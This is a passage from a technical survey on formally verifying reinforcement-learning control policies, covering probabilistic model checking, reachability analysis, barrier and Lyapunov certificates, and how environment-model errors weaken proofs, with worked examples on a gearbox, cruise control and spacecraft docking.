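When the full MDP fits in memory, Storm can calculate the best result any policy could achieve, which helps engineers tell a poor policy from a difficult environment. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) did this for a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. Applying the policy reduced the model from 1,684,220 states to a chain of 5,209. The policy ran out of stock within 200 steps (100 days, because each day has one step for the order and one for the demand) with probability 2.9%, compared with about 3 in 10 billion for the best possible policy.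 As with R3, the risk rises with the horizon, by an average of about 11% for every 25 steps added between 150 and 400.

An "until" query gave a 1.5% probability that stock stays at 5 units or more until it suddenly runs out. About half of the shortages would therefore come without the warning of a low stock level.

By contrast, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) found that the trained policy matched the best possible one. In its 717-state model, built from about 17,000 patient records, the trained policy achieved the maximum survival probability of 87.51%, while the worst policy would achieve 63.3%. This is not surprising, since training began by copying the best policy and then replaced any action that was not optimal. Fixing the policy's actions left all 717 states in the chain but reduced the transitions from 112,821 to 35,045. A further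 analysis found that the previous dose of fluids was the most important input in 93.4% of states. The policy may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which the survival probability would not reveal because the policy is still optimal in the model.

Storm can calculate the best policy itself, and *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear trend in robotics towards generating controllers directly from a specification in this way. Gross gives three reasons to train a policy anyway. First, the calculated policy is a list of actions for numbered states, so it cannot handle a patient who matches none of them, but a network that reads clinical measurements might. Second, checking a single trained policy may still be feasible for models that are too large for Storm to calculate the best one. Third, engineers can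 apply COOL-MC's explanation methods to a trained network, as in the analysis that revealed its reliance on the previous dose.

### Nearly every action correct, and the requirement still fails

A policy's share of correct actions is a poor guide to whether it meets a sequence property. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, provides an extreme example. Large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, without training, and COOL-MC checked the results. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

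$$P_{\ge 1}\bigl(\neg(\text{passenger} \wedge \text{fuel} < 4)\ U\ \text{jobs done} = 2\bigr).$$

One network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states it never reached. The language model then used a list of the mistakes to edit the weights. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0, so at least one of the remaining errors must have been on the taxi's route. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability returned to 1.

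The same work shows that a result depends closely on the formula. Six networks built for two jobs all completed them with probability 1. When Gross changed the task to three jobs, four of the networks still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two had probability 0 of success. The two-job formula is satisfied as soon as the second job is done, so it places no requirement on what the taxi does next.

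Numerical error also matters more when probabilities are small. Gross allowed a margin of 0.0001 for it when comparing Storm's results with the optimum. That margin is harmless for a target near 1, but it is ten times the bound in R3.

Because the method only queries the policy for actions, it also extends to unusual kinds of policy. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies it to policies that run on quantum circuits with hardware noise.

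### Requirements that need a memory

Some LTL formulas depend on what happened earlier in the run, which the current state may not record. The tool translates such a formula into an *automaton*, a small state machine that processes the run step by step and records the history the formula depends on. The automaton for R5 needs three states: "last action was not a shift", "last action was a shift" and "rule broken". The tool combines the automaton with the chain into a *product*, whose states are pairs of a chain state and an automaton state. The probability of breaking R5 is the probability of reaching a pair that contains "rule broken". The counter that turned R6 into a single-action rule was a hand-built automaton of this kind.

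With 3,355 gearbox states, the product for R5 has at most 10,065 states. Other formulas can produce much larger products. For example, a formula might require a test drive to include each of the eight possible shifts between neighbouring gears at least once, in any order. The automaton then needs a state for each of the $2^8 = 256$ combinations of shifts that may already have happened, so the product can have 858,880 states. Each additional event doubles this number. Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system, which rules out formal verification for many large models and long horizons.

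Engineers can sometimes avoid the product by checking the parts separately. If each of the eight shifts is missing from the drive with probability at most 0.001, the probability that any is missing is at most 0.008. This needs only eight simple checks on the original chain, but the true probability may be much lower than the bound.

### Grouping continuous states into boxes

COOL-MC cannot list the states of an engine whose speed varies continuously. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group such states into boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, assumes a known environment without randomness, plus a known probability that the hardware carries out an action wrongly. It works in five steps:

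1. Divide each box into parts where the policy network takes the same action, using branch and bound.
2. For each part, calculate a box that contains every possible next state, once for each way the action might go wrong.
3. Treat the choice between the parts as an open choice in an MDP, because the box doesn't record which part the true state is in.
4. Use PRISM to find the highest probability of failure within $k$ steps.
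5. Split starting boxes whose probability is too high, and repeat.

Suppose a box covers engine speeds from 5,000 to 6,000 rpm, and the policy shifts up from 5,500 rpm. An upshift fails with probability 0.01. The engine gains 300 rpm if the shift fails or if the policy stays in gear. From the lower half of the box, the engine reaches at most 5,800 rpm, so it cannot fail in one step. From the upper half, a failed shift leads to a box from 5,800 to 6,300 rpm. Part of that box is over the 6,000 rpm limit, so the method counts all of it as a failure and gives the whole original box a bound of 0.01. Only engines that start above 5,700 rpm are actually at risk, so splitting the box there would prove that the lower piece is safe for one step.

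Abstraction therefore makes the result less precise. The true probability is never above the calculated one, but it may be far below it. A high bound may mean that the policy is dangerous or only that the boxes are too large, and MOSAIC does not calculate a lower bound that would help to tell which. The errors can also accumulate, because each step starts from boxes that are already too large.

Bacci and Parker tested policies with three layers of 64 units on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. They could look only seven steps ahead:

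| Task | Abstract states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 160,000 at first, 225,000 after 50 refinements | About 50 minutes |
| Pole on a cart | Up to 75,000 | About 30 minutes |

In the standard version of the cart task, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so seven steps cover about a seventh of a second. Listing individual states works less well than the abstraction. When *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) compared the two, listing every state to three decimal places took more than five hours beyond six steps.

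Random policies are harder to check because the probability of an action can vary within a box. Bacci handles this with an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of one number (*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, 2025). Suppose the policy's probability of staying in gear varies from 0 to 1% within the "high revolutions" box. The probability of going over the limit then lies between 0.001 and 0.00299, and the probability of failure within 1,000 steps lies between 0.98% and 2.9%. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds, but Bacci found that the number of boxes grows exponentially as the permitted range shrinks.

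*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the automaton method to these models. The ranges come either from sampled runs or from a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change between nearby states. The second method can produce ranges that start at zero, because its boxes may include transitions that never occur in the samples. Such ranges matter most for questions without a time limit. If the probability of going from high revolutions to over the limit is between 0 and 0.001, the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is at most 0.98%, but the probability of ever failing could be anything from 0 to 100%.

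## Checking sequences in continuous physical systems

Bacci and Parker could look only seven steps ahead with their boxes. Engineers have two other ways to check systems whose states vary continuously. *Reachability analysis* computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system can reach up to a time limit. A *certificate function* assigns a number to each state, and the way this number changes in a single step can prove a property for unlimited time.

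Both methods need equations of motion, $\dot{x} = f(x,u)$, which give the rate of change of the state $x$ under the action $u$. The policy usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action until the next reading. The policy and environment form a *closed loop* because each responds to the other. Below, $g(x)$ is the state that the closed loop reaches from $x$ after one interval.

### Enclosing every reachable state

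Reachability analysis repeats four steps:

1. Take a box that contains every possible current state.
2. Bound the policy's actions over that box, using the same bound propagation as for single-action rules.
3. Calculate a set that contains every state these actions can lead to.
4. Check whether this set touches the unsafe set. If not, enclose it in a box and repeat until the time limit.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), the third step covers the whole interval between two readings, with the action held constant. Bak and Tran's aircraft proof, by contrast, did not cover the time between steps.

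As an example, a cruise controller measures $x$, the car's speed minus the target speed, in metres per second. Once a second, the policy changes the speed by $u = -0.5x$, so the next difference is $x + u$. The car starts 2 to 4 metres per second too fast, and it must never be more than 1 metre per second too slow. The difference halves every second, so the car stays above the target speed and never breaks the rule.

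Simple interval bounds don't show this. When $x$ is between 2 and 4, $u$ is between −2 and −1, and the bounds on $x + u$ are 0 and 3. The lower bound combines a car that is 2 too fast with the braking meant for a car that is 4 too fast. The next step starts from this wider range and makes the same mistake again. Splitting the starting range reduces the error:

| Step | True range | One box | Two boxes | Four boxes |
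|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.75 to 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.5 to 3 | −0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −3 to 3.75 | −1.38 to 2.13 | −0.56 to 1.31 |

With one box, the enclosure passes −1 at the second step, so the result is undecided. Two boxes are enough to prove the rule for two steps, and four are enough for all three. But every box becomes 1.5 times as wide at each step, so halving the boxes delays the failure by only one or two steps. As with network inputs, splitting also takes much more computation when there are many variables. Halving every side of a twelve-dimensional box, for example, produces 4,096 boxes.

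*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls the box-by-box method *concrete* reachability. The alternative, *symbolic* reachability, works better because it expresses later states in terms of the starting state. In the example, $x_1 = 0.5x_0$ and $x_2 = 0.25x_0$, which gives the true ranges without splitting. A neural policy is rarely this simple, but linear bounds can replace the exact formula. If the network's output is always within 0.1 of $-0.5x$, then $x_1$ is within 0.1 of $0.5x_0$, and the total error never exceeds 0.2, however many steps follow. In a system that amplifies small differences instead of halving them, the error would keep growing.

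The shape of the enclosure matters too. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, and this overestimate can recur at every step. Akinwande and colleagues suspect this *wrapping error* is why their tool, CLIPPER, was slower on turning vehicles than CORA, which uses more flexible shapes. Exact sets avoid such errors, but their complexity grows with the number of ReLU units that could be either active or inactive, as *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows. That number depends on the sizes of the starting set and the network, and on the number of steps.

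### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for verifying continuous systems, with a category for neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Three of the benchmarks show the kind of property involved:

- **Cruise control:** the car ahead brakes suddenly. For 5 seconds, the controlled car must stay at least 10 metres behind it, plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at its own speed.
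- **Navigation:** a robot must avoid a square obstacle for 6 seconds and be inside a goal square at the end.
- **Docking:** a spacecraft approaching another must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds. The limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance.

The table gives the time each tool took to prove a property. A dash means that the tool's results do not include the benchmark.

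| Benchmark | Time limit in the property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, standard policy | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust policy | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold a height | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | Undecided |
| Double pendulum, less robust policy | 1 s | Undecided | 67 s | – | 825 s |
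| Docking | 40 s | Undecided | – | – | Undecided |
| CartPole: balance a pole | 10 s | 227 s, smaller starting set | Undecided | – | – |

Only the docking policy and the two navigation policies are known to have been trained with reinforcement learning. The networks for the unicycle, both pendulums, the airplane and attitude control imitate another controller, as does at least one of the three networks that steady a cart on a spring. The cruise controller appears to imitate one that plans several steps ahead. Sasaki and colleagues do not say how the quadrotor, CartPole and vertical collision-avoidance networks were trained. Most of these results therefore show what the tools can do with neural controllers in general, as the ACAS Xu results did for single actions.

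The navigation policies show that the training method can greatly affect how hard a policy is to verify. Developers trained the standard policy on individual states and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA proved the property about 180 times as fast for the robust policy. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard policy but 25 for the robust one.

Nobody proved the docking property for the full range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property's nonlinear speed limit. CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grew uncontrollably, although its simulations looked stable. The starting conditions also leave little room for error. When the spacecraft starts 70 metres away along both axes, the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and it may already be moving at 0.396. JuliaReach proved the property after the range of starting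 velocities was halved.

CartPole is difficult because its policy acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only after reducing six starting ranges to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. A proof for a smaller starting set is still valid, but it may cover very few of the conditions the system will meet.

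The tools also found real violations. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all showed that the airplane and one of the double-pendulum controllers break their specifications. For the single pendulum, the same three tools proved the property, while immrax found a violation. The reason is that immrax lets the policy update its action continuously instead of holding it between readings, so it was analysing a different closed loop. (For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but describe it as a proof in the text.)

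Little changed from 2025, when the competition used the same benchmarks, except that JuliaReach became much faster. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of the 2025 problems. It proved six of the eight properties that hold, including the cruise-control property in half a second. Neither CLIPPER nor any other tool in their comparison proved the quadrotor or docking property.

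### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* $B$ separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(g(x)) \le 0$.

These conditions guarantee safety. By the first condition, $B(s_0) \le 0$. By the third, if $B(s_t) \le 0$, then $B(s_{t+1}) \le 0$. So $B$ is at most zero in every state of the run, and by the second condition none of these states is unsafe. The proof holds for runs of any length. It is k-induction with $k = 1$, and the set where $B(x) \le 0$ is the invariant.

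For the cruise controller, $B(x) = -x$ works. It is at most −2 at the start and above 1 in every unsafe state. If $x$ is zero or more, so is $0.5x$, which satisfies the third condition. This proves that the car will never be more than 1 metre per second too slow, whereas the enclosure with one box failed after two seconds.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function shows that the system stays out of trouble, but not that it gets anywhere. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ shows that the system approaches a target state $x^*$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give these conditions in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*:

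$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(g(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for all } x \ne x^*.$$

$V$ behaves like stored energy that drains away until the system comes to rest. Along any run, it keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some number $c \ge 0$. If $c$ were above zero, $V$ would stay between $c$ and its starting value throughout the run. If $V$ and $g$ are continuous and the set of states with $V$ in this range is closed and bounded, $V$ would fall by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ at every step. After more than $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ steps, $V$ would be negative, which is impossible. So $c = 0$, and the state approaches the target. For the cruise controller, $V(x) = |x|$ works because it halves at every step.

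In practice, engineers verify the conditions only inside a box, and the proof no longer covers a run that leaves it. They choose a level $\rho$ such that the set where $V(x) \le \rho$ lies inside the box, and prove that every step from a state in that set stays in the box and, except at the target, lowers $V$. A run that starts in the set then never leaves it. Li and colleagues check only states below the chosen level for this decrease, because requiring it throughout the box would often reject a valid certificate.

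### Verifying a learned certificate

For a neural policy, engineers usually have to train a second network to serve as the certificate. Training penalises this network wherever a sampled state breaks one of the conditions. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that this training alone does not make the network a certificate, because the conditions may fail between the samples.

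Verification has to cover every state in the region. Li and colleagues combine the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate into a single function,

$$F(x) = V(x) - V(f(x, \pi(x))),$$

where $f$ now gives the next state directly. They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that $F$ is positive, just as for a single-action rule.

The target needs special treatment because $F$ is zero there. One example program requires $V(g(x)) < 0.9\,V(x) + 0.000001$. For runs that stay in the region, this proves that $V$ falls to about 0.00001, so the system ends up close to the target but may not converge to it.

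When the verifier finds a counterexample, the usual response is to add it to the training data, retrain and verify again. This loop is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes it as working surprisingly well on many kinds of problem, given that the training half is imprecise. Mistakes in training can't make the final proof wrong, but the loop may never finish.

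### A spacecraft that docks

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to the same docking task that the ARCH-COMP tools later failed on, though with different networks and much closer starting positions. The spacecraft weighs 12 kilograms and has thrusters that exert up to 1 newton in each of two directions. It must eventually reach a square 0.7 metres wide around its target, obey the speed limit on the way, and stay within a larger square around the starting region.

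Policies trained with reinforcement learning alone gave uneven results. In 4,000 simulated runs, a policy with two layers of 16 units docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 30% of runs. One with two layers of 64 units docked and obeyed the limit in every run. Similar policies took 50 to 59 steps to dock on average, and Mandal and colleagues did not expect bounded model checking to work over that many steps. The spacecraft's spiral paths also made it hard to find an invariant by hand.

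Their certificate combines the two kinds of function. With constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, it must satisfy:

- $V(x) \le \beta$ for every starting state.
- $V(x) \ge \alpha$ for every unsafe state.
- If $V(x) \le \beta$ and $x$ is not a goal state, then $V(g(x)) \le V(x) - \varepsilon$.

$V$ starts at $\beta$ or below and falls until the spacecraft docks, so it never rises to the unsafe level $\alpha$. If $V$ cannot go below $m$, docking takes at most about $(\beta - m)/\varepsilon$ steps. This limit can be very loose. Mandal and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, so if $V$ never went below −10, the certificate would guarantee docking only within about 110 million steps.

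The policy had two layers of 20 units and the certificate two layers of 30. CEGIS retrained both networks together, so the proof applies to the final policy, not the one reinforcement learning first produced. Mandal and colleagues tested five starting regions, with five runs of up to 12 hours on each. The smallest region extended 1 metre either side of the target in each direction, and the largest 5 metres. The standard method succeeded in one of 25 runs, on the smallest region.

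Two changes helped. The first was to fix the certificate's value for all goal and unsafe states, so the network had to learn values only for the remaining states. This *filtered* certificate succeeded in all five runs for the 2-metre region, taking about two hours on average, and in two of five for the 3-metre region, but it failed for the larger regions.

The second change was to combine several policies, each with its own certificate. The first policy guides the spacecraft to the goal from a small region. The next only has to reach the states that the first certificate covers, where the first policy takes over. With five policies, Mandal and colleagues covered starting positions up to 11 metres either side of the target. This took 5.7 hours counting only the fastest run at each stage, or 7.7 hours using the average run for the last stage. The deployed controller consists of five networks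 and a rule for switching between them. Its guarantee covers unlimited time, but the speed limit is proved only at the time steps, not between them.

### Newer certified controllers

Later methods aim to produce certificates that are easier to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) mentions an extra stage in which a smaller network learns to copy the trained certificate before verification. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a policy together with a *contraction metric*, a measure of distance under which any two runs move closer together. The method uses bound propagation because exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deep networks.

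Tighter bounds are another option. Interval bounds are often too loose to be useful for a Lyapunov function over a large region, so *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also uses limits on the function's slope and curvature. Each bound takes more computation, but fewer regions need splitting.

Certificates can also cover random disturbances. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained policies and certificates for four systems with such disturbances and proved in each case that the system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with probability at least 0.95. That allows a failure probability of up to 0.05, which would be far too high for a limit like the gearbox's $10^{-5}$. The paper also found certificates for systems with three to five dimensions where an earlier method had failed.

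### Comparing the two methods

| | Reachability | Certificate function |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fixed; 1 to 40 seconds in the ARCH-COMP examples above | Unlimited |
| Dimension | Up to 12 state variables in ARCH-COMP, with a small starting set | Four in the docking study |
| What engineers must supply | Policy, equations of motion, starting set, unsafe set and time limit | The same without a time limit, plus a candidate certificate and a region to check |
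| If the proof fails | The enclosure may be too loose, or the system may be unsafe | The certificate may be wrong, or the system may be unsafe |

Reachability analysis examines only states near the system's actual path, so it can handle a 12-dimensional quadrotor for a few seconds. A certificate must satisfy its conditions throughout a region, including states that no run visits, so the examples are small. Kaulen and colleagues list two benchmarks from the 2025 neural network verification competition that concern certificates, and their networks have 275 to about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

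Both methods usually require complete equations of motion. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods that learn barrier functions and policies together have this requirement, and many also rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

### Whether a certificate only moves the burden of proof

A sceptic could object that certificates solve nothing, because engineers who wanted to prove something about one neural network must now find a second network and prove something about both. Complexity theory gives this objection some support. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that verifying a piecewise-linear Lyapunov function, such as a ReLU network, is co-NP-complete. In the worst case, that is as hard as proving a single-action rule for a ReLU network.

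But checking the certificate can be a much smaller problem than checking the steps directly. Checking 50 steps of the docking policy directly would take 50 copies of its 40 units, or 2,000 units, and would not cover any later steps. Checking the certificate takes one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, or 160 units, and covers every later step too. No one has to trust the process that found the certificate, since a bad candidate fails verification.

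The objection is right about the search, because the conditions don't tell engineers how to find a suitable function, and 24 of the 25 standard runs in the docking study ended without one. A failed search doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, so engineers may search for days without learning whether it is safe. For a five-second manoeuvre, reachability is often the better choice because it doesn't require a search for a certificate. For a system that runs indefinitely, the enclosure would eventually become too loose to be useful, unless it settles into a set that the system never leaves. Such a set is an invariant, so it serves the same purpose as a barrier function.

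## How errors in the environment model weaken a proof

Every proof about a sequence of states, including those that use bounded model checking or barrier functions, applies to a model of the environment, so engineers need to know how much an error in that model can change the result.

### How small errors add up

With a frozen policy, the real car and the model are two Markov chains. The *total variation* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that in every state, the model's distribution for the next state is within total variation $e$ of the real one. A bound for $H$ steps follows:

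1. The two distributions overlap. If we take the smaller of the two probabilities for each next state and add them up, the total is at least $1-e$.
2. We can therefore pair a real run with a model run so that, from the same state, both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-e$.
3. While the runs are still together, the same argument applies to the next step. After $H$ steps they are identical with probability at least $(1-e)^H$.
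4. An event such as "the engine exceeds 6,000 rpm" happens in both of two identical runs or in neither. Its probability in the model and its real probability therefore differ by at most

$$1-(1-e)^H \le He.$$

In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound for chains with finitely or infinitely many states and show that it is tight. In the worst case, failure is impossible in the model but has probability $e$ at each step in reality.

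The gearbox's limit of $10^{-5}$ leaves very little room for error in the model. Over 1,000 steps, $e = 10^{-8}$ gives $He = 10^{-5}$, which uses up the whole limit. If the failure probability in the model is 0.000004, $e$ can be at most $6 \times 10^{-9}$. A model with $e = 10^{-8}$ is so accurate that, by another result of Bian and Abate, someone who saw one 1,000-step run and had to guess whether it came from the car or the model would be right at most 50.0005% of the time.

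### When the bound is too pessimistic

The bound covers the worst case, in which every error occurs at every step and always leads to failure. In the three-state gearbox model, an upshift at high revolutions fails one time in 1,000. A model that left out this failure would have $e = 0.001$, and over 1,000 steps the bound would allow a difference of 63%. The actual difference is 0.98%, because the engine is at high revolutions in only about one step in 100.

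*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version of the bound for expected reward that averages the model's error over the states the policy visits in the real environment. This version is usually much tighter, but engineers have to know which states those are, and an inaccurate model may predict them incorrectly.

Total variation is also a poor measure for smooth, nearly deterministic systems. If the car's next speed is exactly 20 metres per second and the model predicts 20.01, the total variation is 1, its maximum. Jiang shows that distance is a better measure if the value of a state changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A prediction error of 0.01 then changes the value by at most $0.01L$. Failure probabilities are often less smooth, so $L$ can be enormous close to the unsafe set. For example, an increase from 5,999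 to 6,001 rpm can take an engine over its limit.

The standard bound on error in expected reward is the *simulation lemma*. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this bound can exceed the largest possible error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no value, and so no error, can exceed 100. If $e = 0.02$ and the rewards are known exactly, the old bound is 198 and the paper's new bound is 66. The old proof counts another 2% of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has reached 100%. The paper also gives a two-state example whose error equals the new bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how the model is learned.

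### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Engineers who know the transition probabilities only roughly can use an interval MDP, as Bacci did for random policies. The real probabilities can be any that respect its lower and upper limits and add up to 1. For a frozen policy, the highest possible probability of failure within $k$ steps is

$$p_k(s) = \max_{\mu} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,p_{k-1}(s'),$$

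where $\mu$ ranges over the distributions allowed in state $s$. The maximum is easy to find. The program first gives every next state its lower limit. It then gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state up to its upper limit, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. This method is *robust value iteration*, and according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), both PRISM and Storm include it.

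In the earlier gearbox example, the intervals give a failure probability between 0.98% and 2.9% over 1,000 steps. This range is far narrower than the general bound gives, because the calculation accounts for how rarely the engine reaches high revolutions.

General temporal-logic formulas are harder to verify when a transition's probability interval starts at zero, because the transition may then be absent in the worst case. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* shows that faster methods work when every possible transition has a lower limit above zero, and applies them to drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

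### Estimating the intervals from data

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual way to obtain the intervals. Engineers count how often each next state followed each state and action, then use the counts to calculate a confidence interval for each transition. To make all the intervals correct together with probability $1-\delta$, they divide $\delta$ equally among the transitions.

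The gearbox table has 3,355 states, so with a frozen policy there are about 11.3 million pairs of a state and a next state. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only about 4 in a billion. If a transition has never occurred in $n$ tries, the upper limit on its probability is about $20/n$, compared with $3.7/n$ for a single 95% interval. Covering the whole table therefore takes only about five times as much data. Rare events require much more data, since an upper limit of $10^{-8}$ takes about 2 billion tries from a single state. If a state has no data, the interval for each of its transitions is 0 to 1.

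A result from such a model contains two probabilities. "Failure probability at most 2%, with 95% confidence" means that at most 2% of trips fail, unless the data were among the 5% of samples that give wrong intervals.

Separate intervals can also be wider than necessary. One worn clutch affects upshifts in every state, but an interval model allows the clutch to be worn in one state and new in the next. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. Its probability of success at each position is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and the reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are not. Each interval from the data limits the possible values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and together these limits can tighten the interval even at a position the rover has never visited. If no values satisfy all the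 limits, the assumed formula is probably wrong. Finding the exact best policy for all the remaining values is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues use over-approximations, which they added to PRISM. On their benchmarks, this gave substantially tighter results than separate intervals.

Engineers who only need to know whether a policy meets a target don't have to estimate every transition precisely. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps sampling until every model that would give the opposite answer fits the data badly enough to be ruled out. Ruling out these models is hard because a model that misses the target can lie between two that meet it. In the paper's example, the target is a value above 0, and two models give the policy values of 0.87 and 0.13, but the model halfway between them gives −0.15. The method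 also assumes that engineers can sample any state and action they choose, which is easier in a simulator than on a road.

### Disturbances in equations of motion

For physical systems, engineers can add an unknown but limited disturbance $w$ to the equations of motion. In the cruise-control example, the next difference from the target speed becomes $0.5x + w$. If the model is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres per second in one step, the errors add up to at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4 metres per second. The car never falls further than that below the target speed, and the rule allows a shortfall of 1 metre per second. The rule would still hold for errors of up to 0.5 metres per second per step.

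The earlier barrier function $B(x) = -x$ no longer works as a certificate, though, because a car at exactly the target speed can now drop below it. $B(x) = -x - 0.4$ does work. Gupta's *Safety Verification of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* applies the same idea to controllers that plan with a learned model, and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a set of starting states is safe under bounded noise.

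The difficult part is finding a true limit on $w$. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare simple equations for a wheeled robot with a detailed simulator. They start both in the same state, apply the same action and record the difference after one step. Because the simulator is random, they repeat this 1,000 times for each action at each point of a grid, then add a margin for the states between grid points. An earlier controller, designed as if the simulator were not random, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new one hit none.

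Sangeerth and colleagues' formal guarantee is weaker than that result suggests. It holds with a probability of at least 95.95% and covers only the average path, which can pass safely between two obstacles even when individual runs hit them. It applies to a real robot only if the simulator is close to reality, and they leave measurements on real systems to future work.

### Running the policy instead of analysing it

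Engineers can avoid analysing a model altogether by running the policy many times and counting failures. If the probability of failure per run is $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95% confidence that $p$ is below some limit, engineers need enough clean runs to make this probability at most 0.05 when $p$ equals the limit:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

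A limit of $10^{-5}$ requires about 300,000 runs without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 474,000. A policy's true failure probability must be well below the limit for the policy to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure.

$n$ does not depend on the size of the network or the number of states. But the starting conditions must be sampled from the same distribution that will occur in use, and the result covers only runs of the tested length. If each run is a 17-minute drive, 300,000 runs take about nine and a half years of continuous driving, so most engineers would use a simulator.

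A simulator's errors affect the results of tests run in it. If the simulator is off by $e = 10^{-6}$ per step, the earlier bound gives a total error of 0.001 over 1,000 steps. After 300,000 clean runs, engineers could claim only that the real failure probability is below 0.00101, about 100 times the limit they wanted.

### A racing car steered by lidar

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) tested whether proofs about a model predicted how a small racing car would behave in a real corridor. The car's only sensor was a lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many laser rays. A network turned these distances into a steering angle, while the throttle stayed constant. The model consisted of equations of motion and a formula for the distance the lidar should measure along each ray, given the car's position and the walls.

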